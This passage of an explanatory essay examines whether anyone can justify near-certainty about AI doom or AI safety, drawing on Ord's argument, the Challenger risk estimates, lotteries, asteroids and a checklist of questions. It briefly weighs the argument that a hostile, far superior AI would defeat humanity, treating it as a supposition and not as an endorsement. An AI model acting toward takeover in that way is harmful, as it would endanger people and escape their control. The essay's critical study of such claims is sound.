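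Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### What 99.9% confidence demands

If you are 99.9% sure of each claim you make, about one in a thousand should be wrong. If you are 99.99% sure, as Yampolskiy is of doom, only one in ten thousand should be. The claims have to be comparable, so a physicist who has correctly predicted thousands of eclipses has not earned the same confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

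NASA's managers greatly overestimated the safety of the space shuttle. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while NASA's working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

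To be 95% confident that someone's error rate was below 1 in 1,000, you would need to see them make about 3,000 comparable claims without a mistake. Nobody has a record like that for claims such as "superintelligence will kill everyone" or "AI will never wipe out humanity".

A rougher check is to compare experts who disagree. Yampolskiy is almost certain of doom, and LeCun is not worried at all. Both have spent decades in computer science, and at least one of them is badly wrong. So an expert's certainty is not enough to make a claim about this subject 99.9% reliable. An outsider who wants to be that sure needs a reason to think that one of them is mistaken and the other isn't.

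Near certainty is sometimes justified. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, if people could not correctly judge probabilities below one in a million, they could not run lotteries. You can be more than 99.9999% sure that your ticket will lose, because you know how the draw works and how many tickets there are. Astronomers can be similarly confident about large asteroids. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, they have worked out the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000.

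Renwick made a categorical claim of his own in 2016, that extinction within ten years was "not going to happen". He was right, and he had good grounds, because the extinction McPherson predicted would have required the climate to warm far faster than any known process could make it. Renwick was also disputing only one mechanism over a short period, which is much easier than ruling out every danger for a century.

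Yudkowsky's supporters can argue that near-certainty about his claim is justified in a similar way. Anyone can be more than 99.9% sure that Stockfish will beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict a single move. If a hostile AI were as far ahead of people as Stockfish is of a beginner, we should be about as sure that it would win. This is a good reason to be confident about the outcome of a conflict, but it doesn't support the earlier steps of the argument, that the AI would be that far ahead and would be hostile or indifferent to us. The conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain step.

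### Questions for a categorical claim

These questions apply equally to someone who is certain of doom and someone who is certain of safety.

- What exactly is supposed to happen or not happen, by when, and on what condition?
- What should people see in the next two or three years if the claim is right, and what would make the speaker less certain?
- Has the speaker made similar claims before, and did the date or the danger change when they failed?
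- Does the claim depend on people carrying on as before, or on people taking precautions that they may not take?
- Is the number an estimate of the risk or only an upper limit?
- Which step of the argument is the weakest, and has anyone who disagrees with the conclusion checked it?
- How likely would the outcome be if the main argument turned out to be wrong?
- How often have comparable claims, made with the same confidence, been right?
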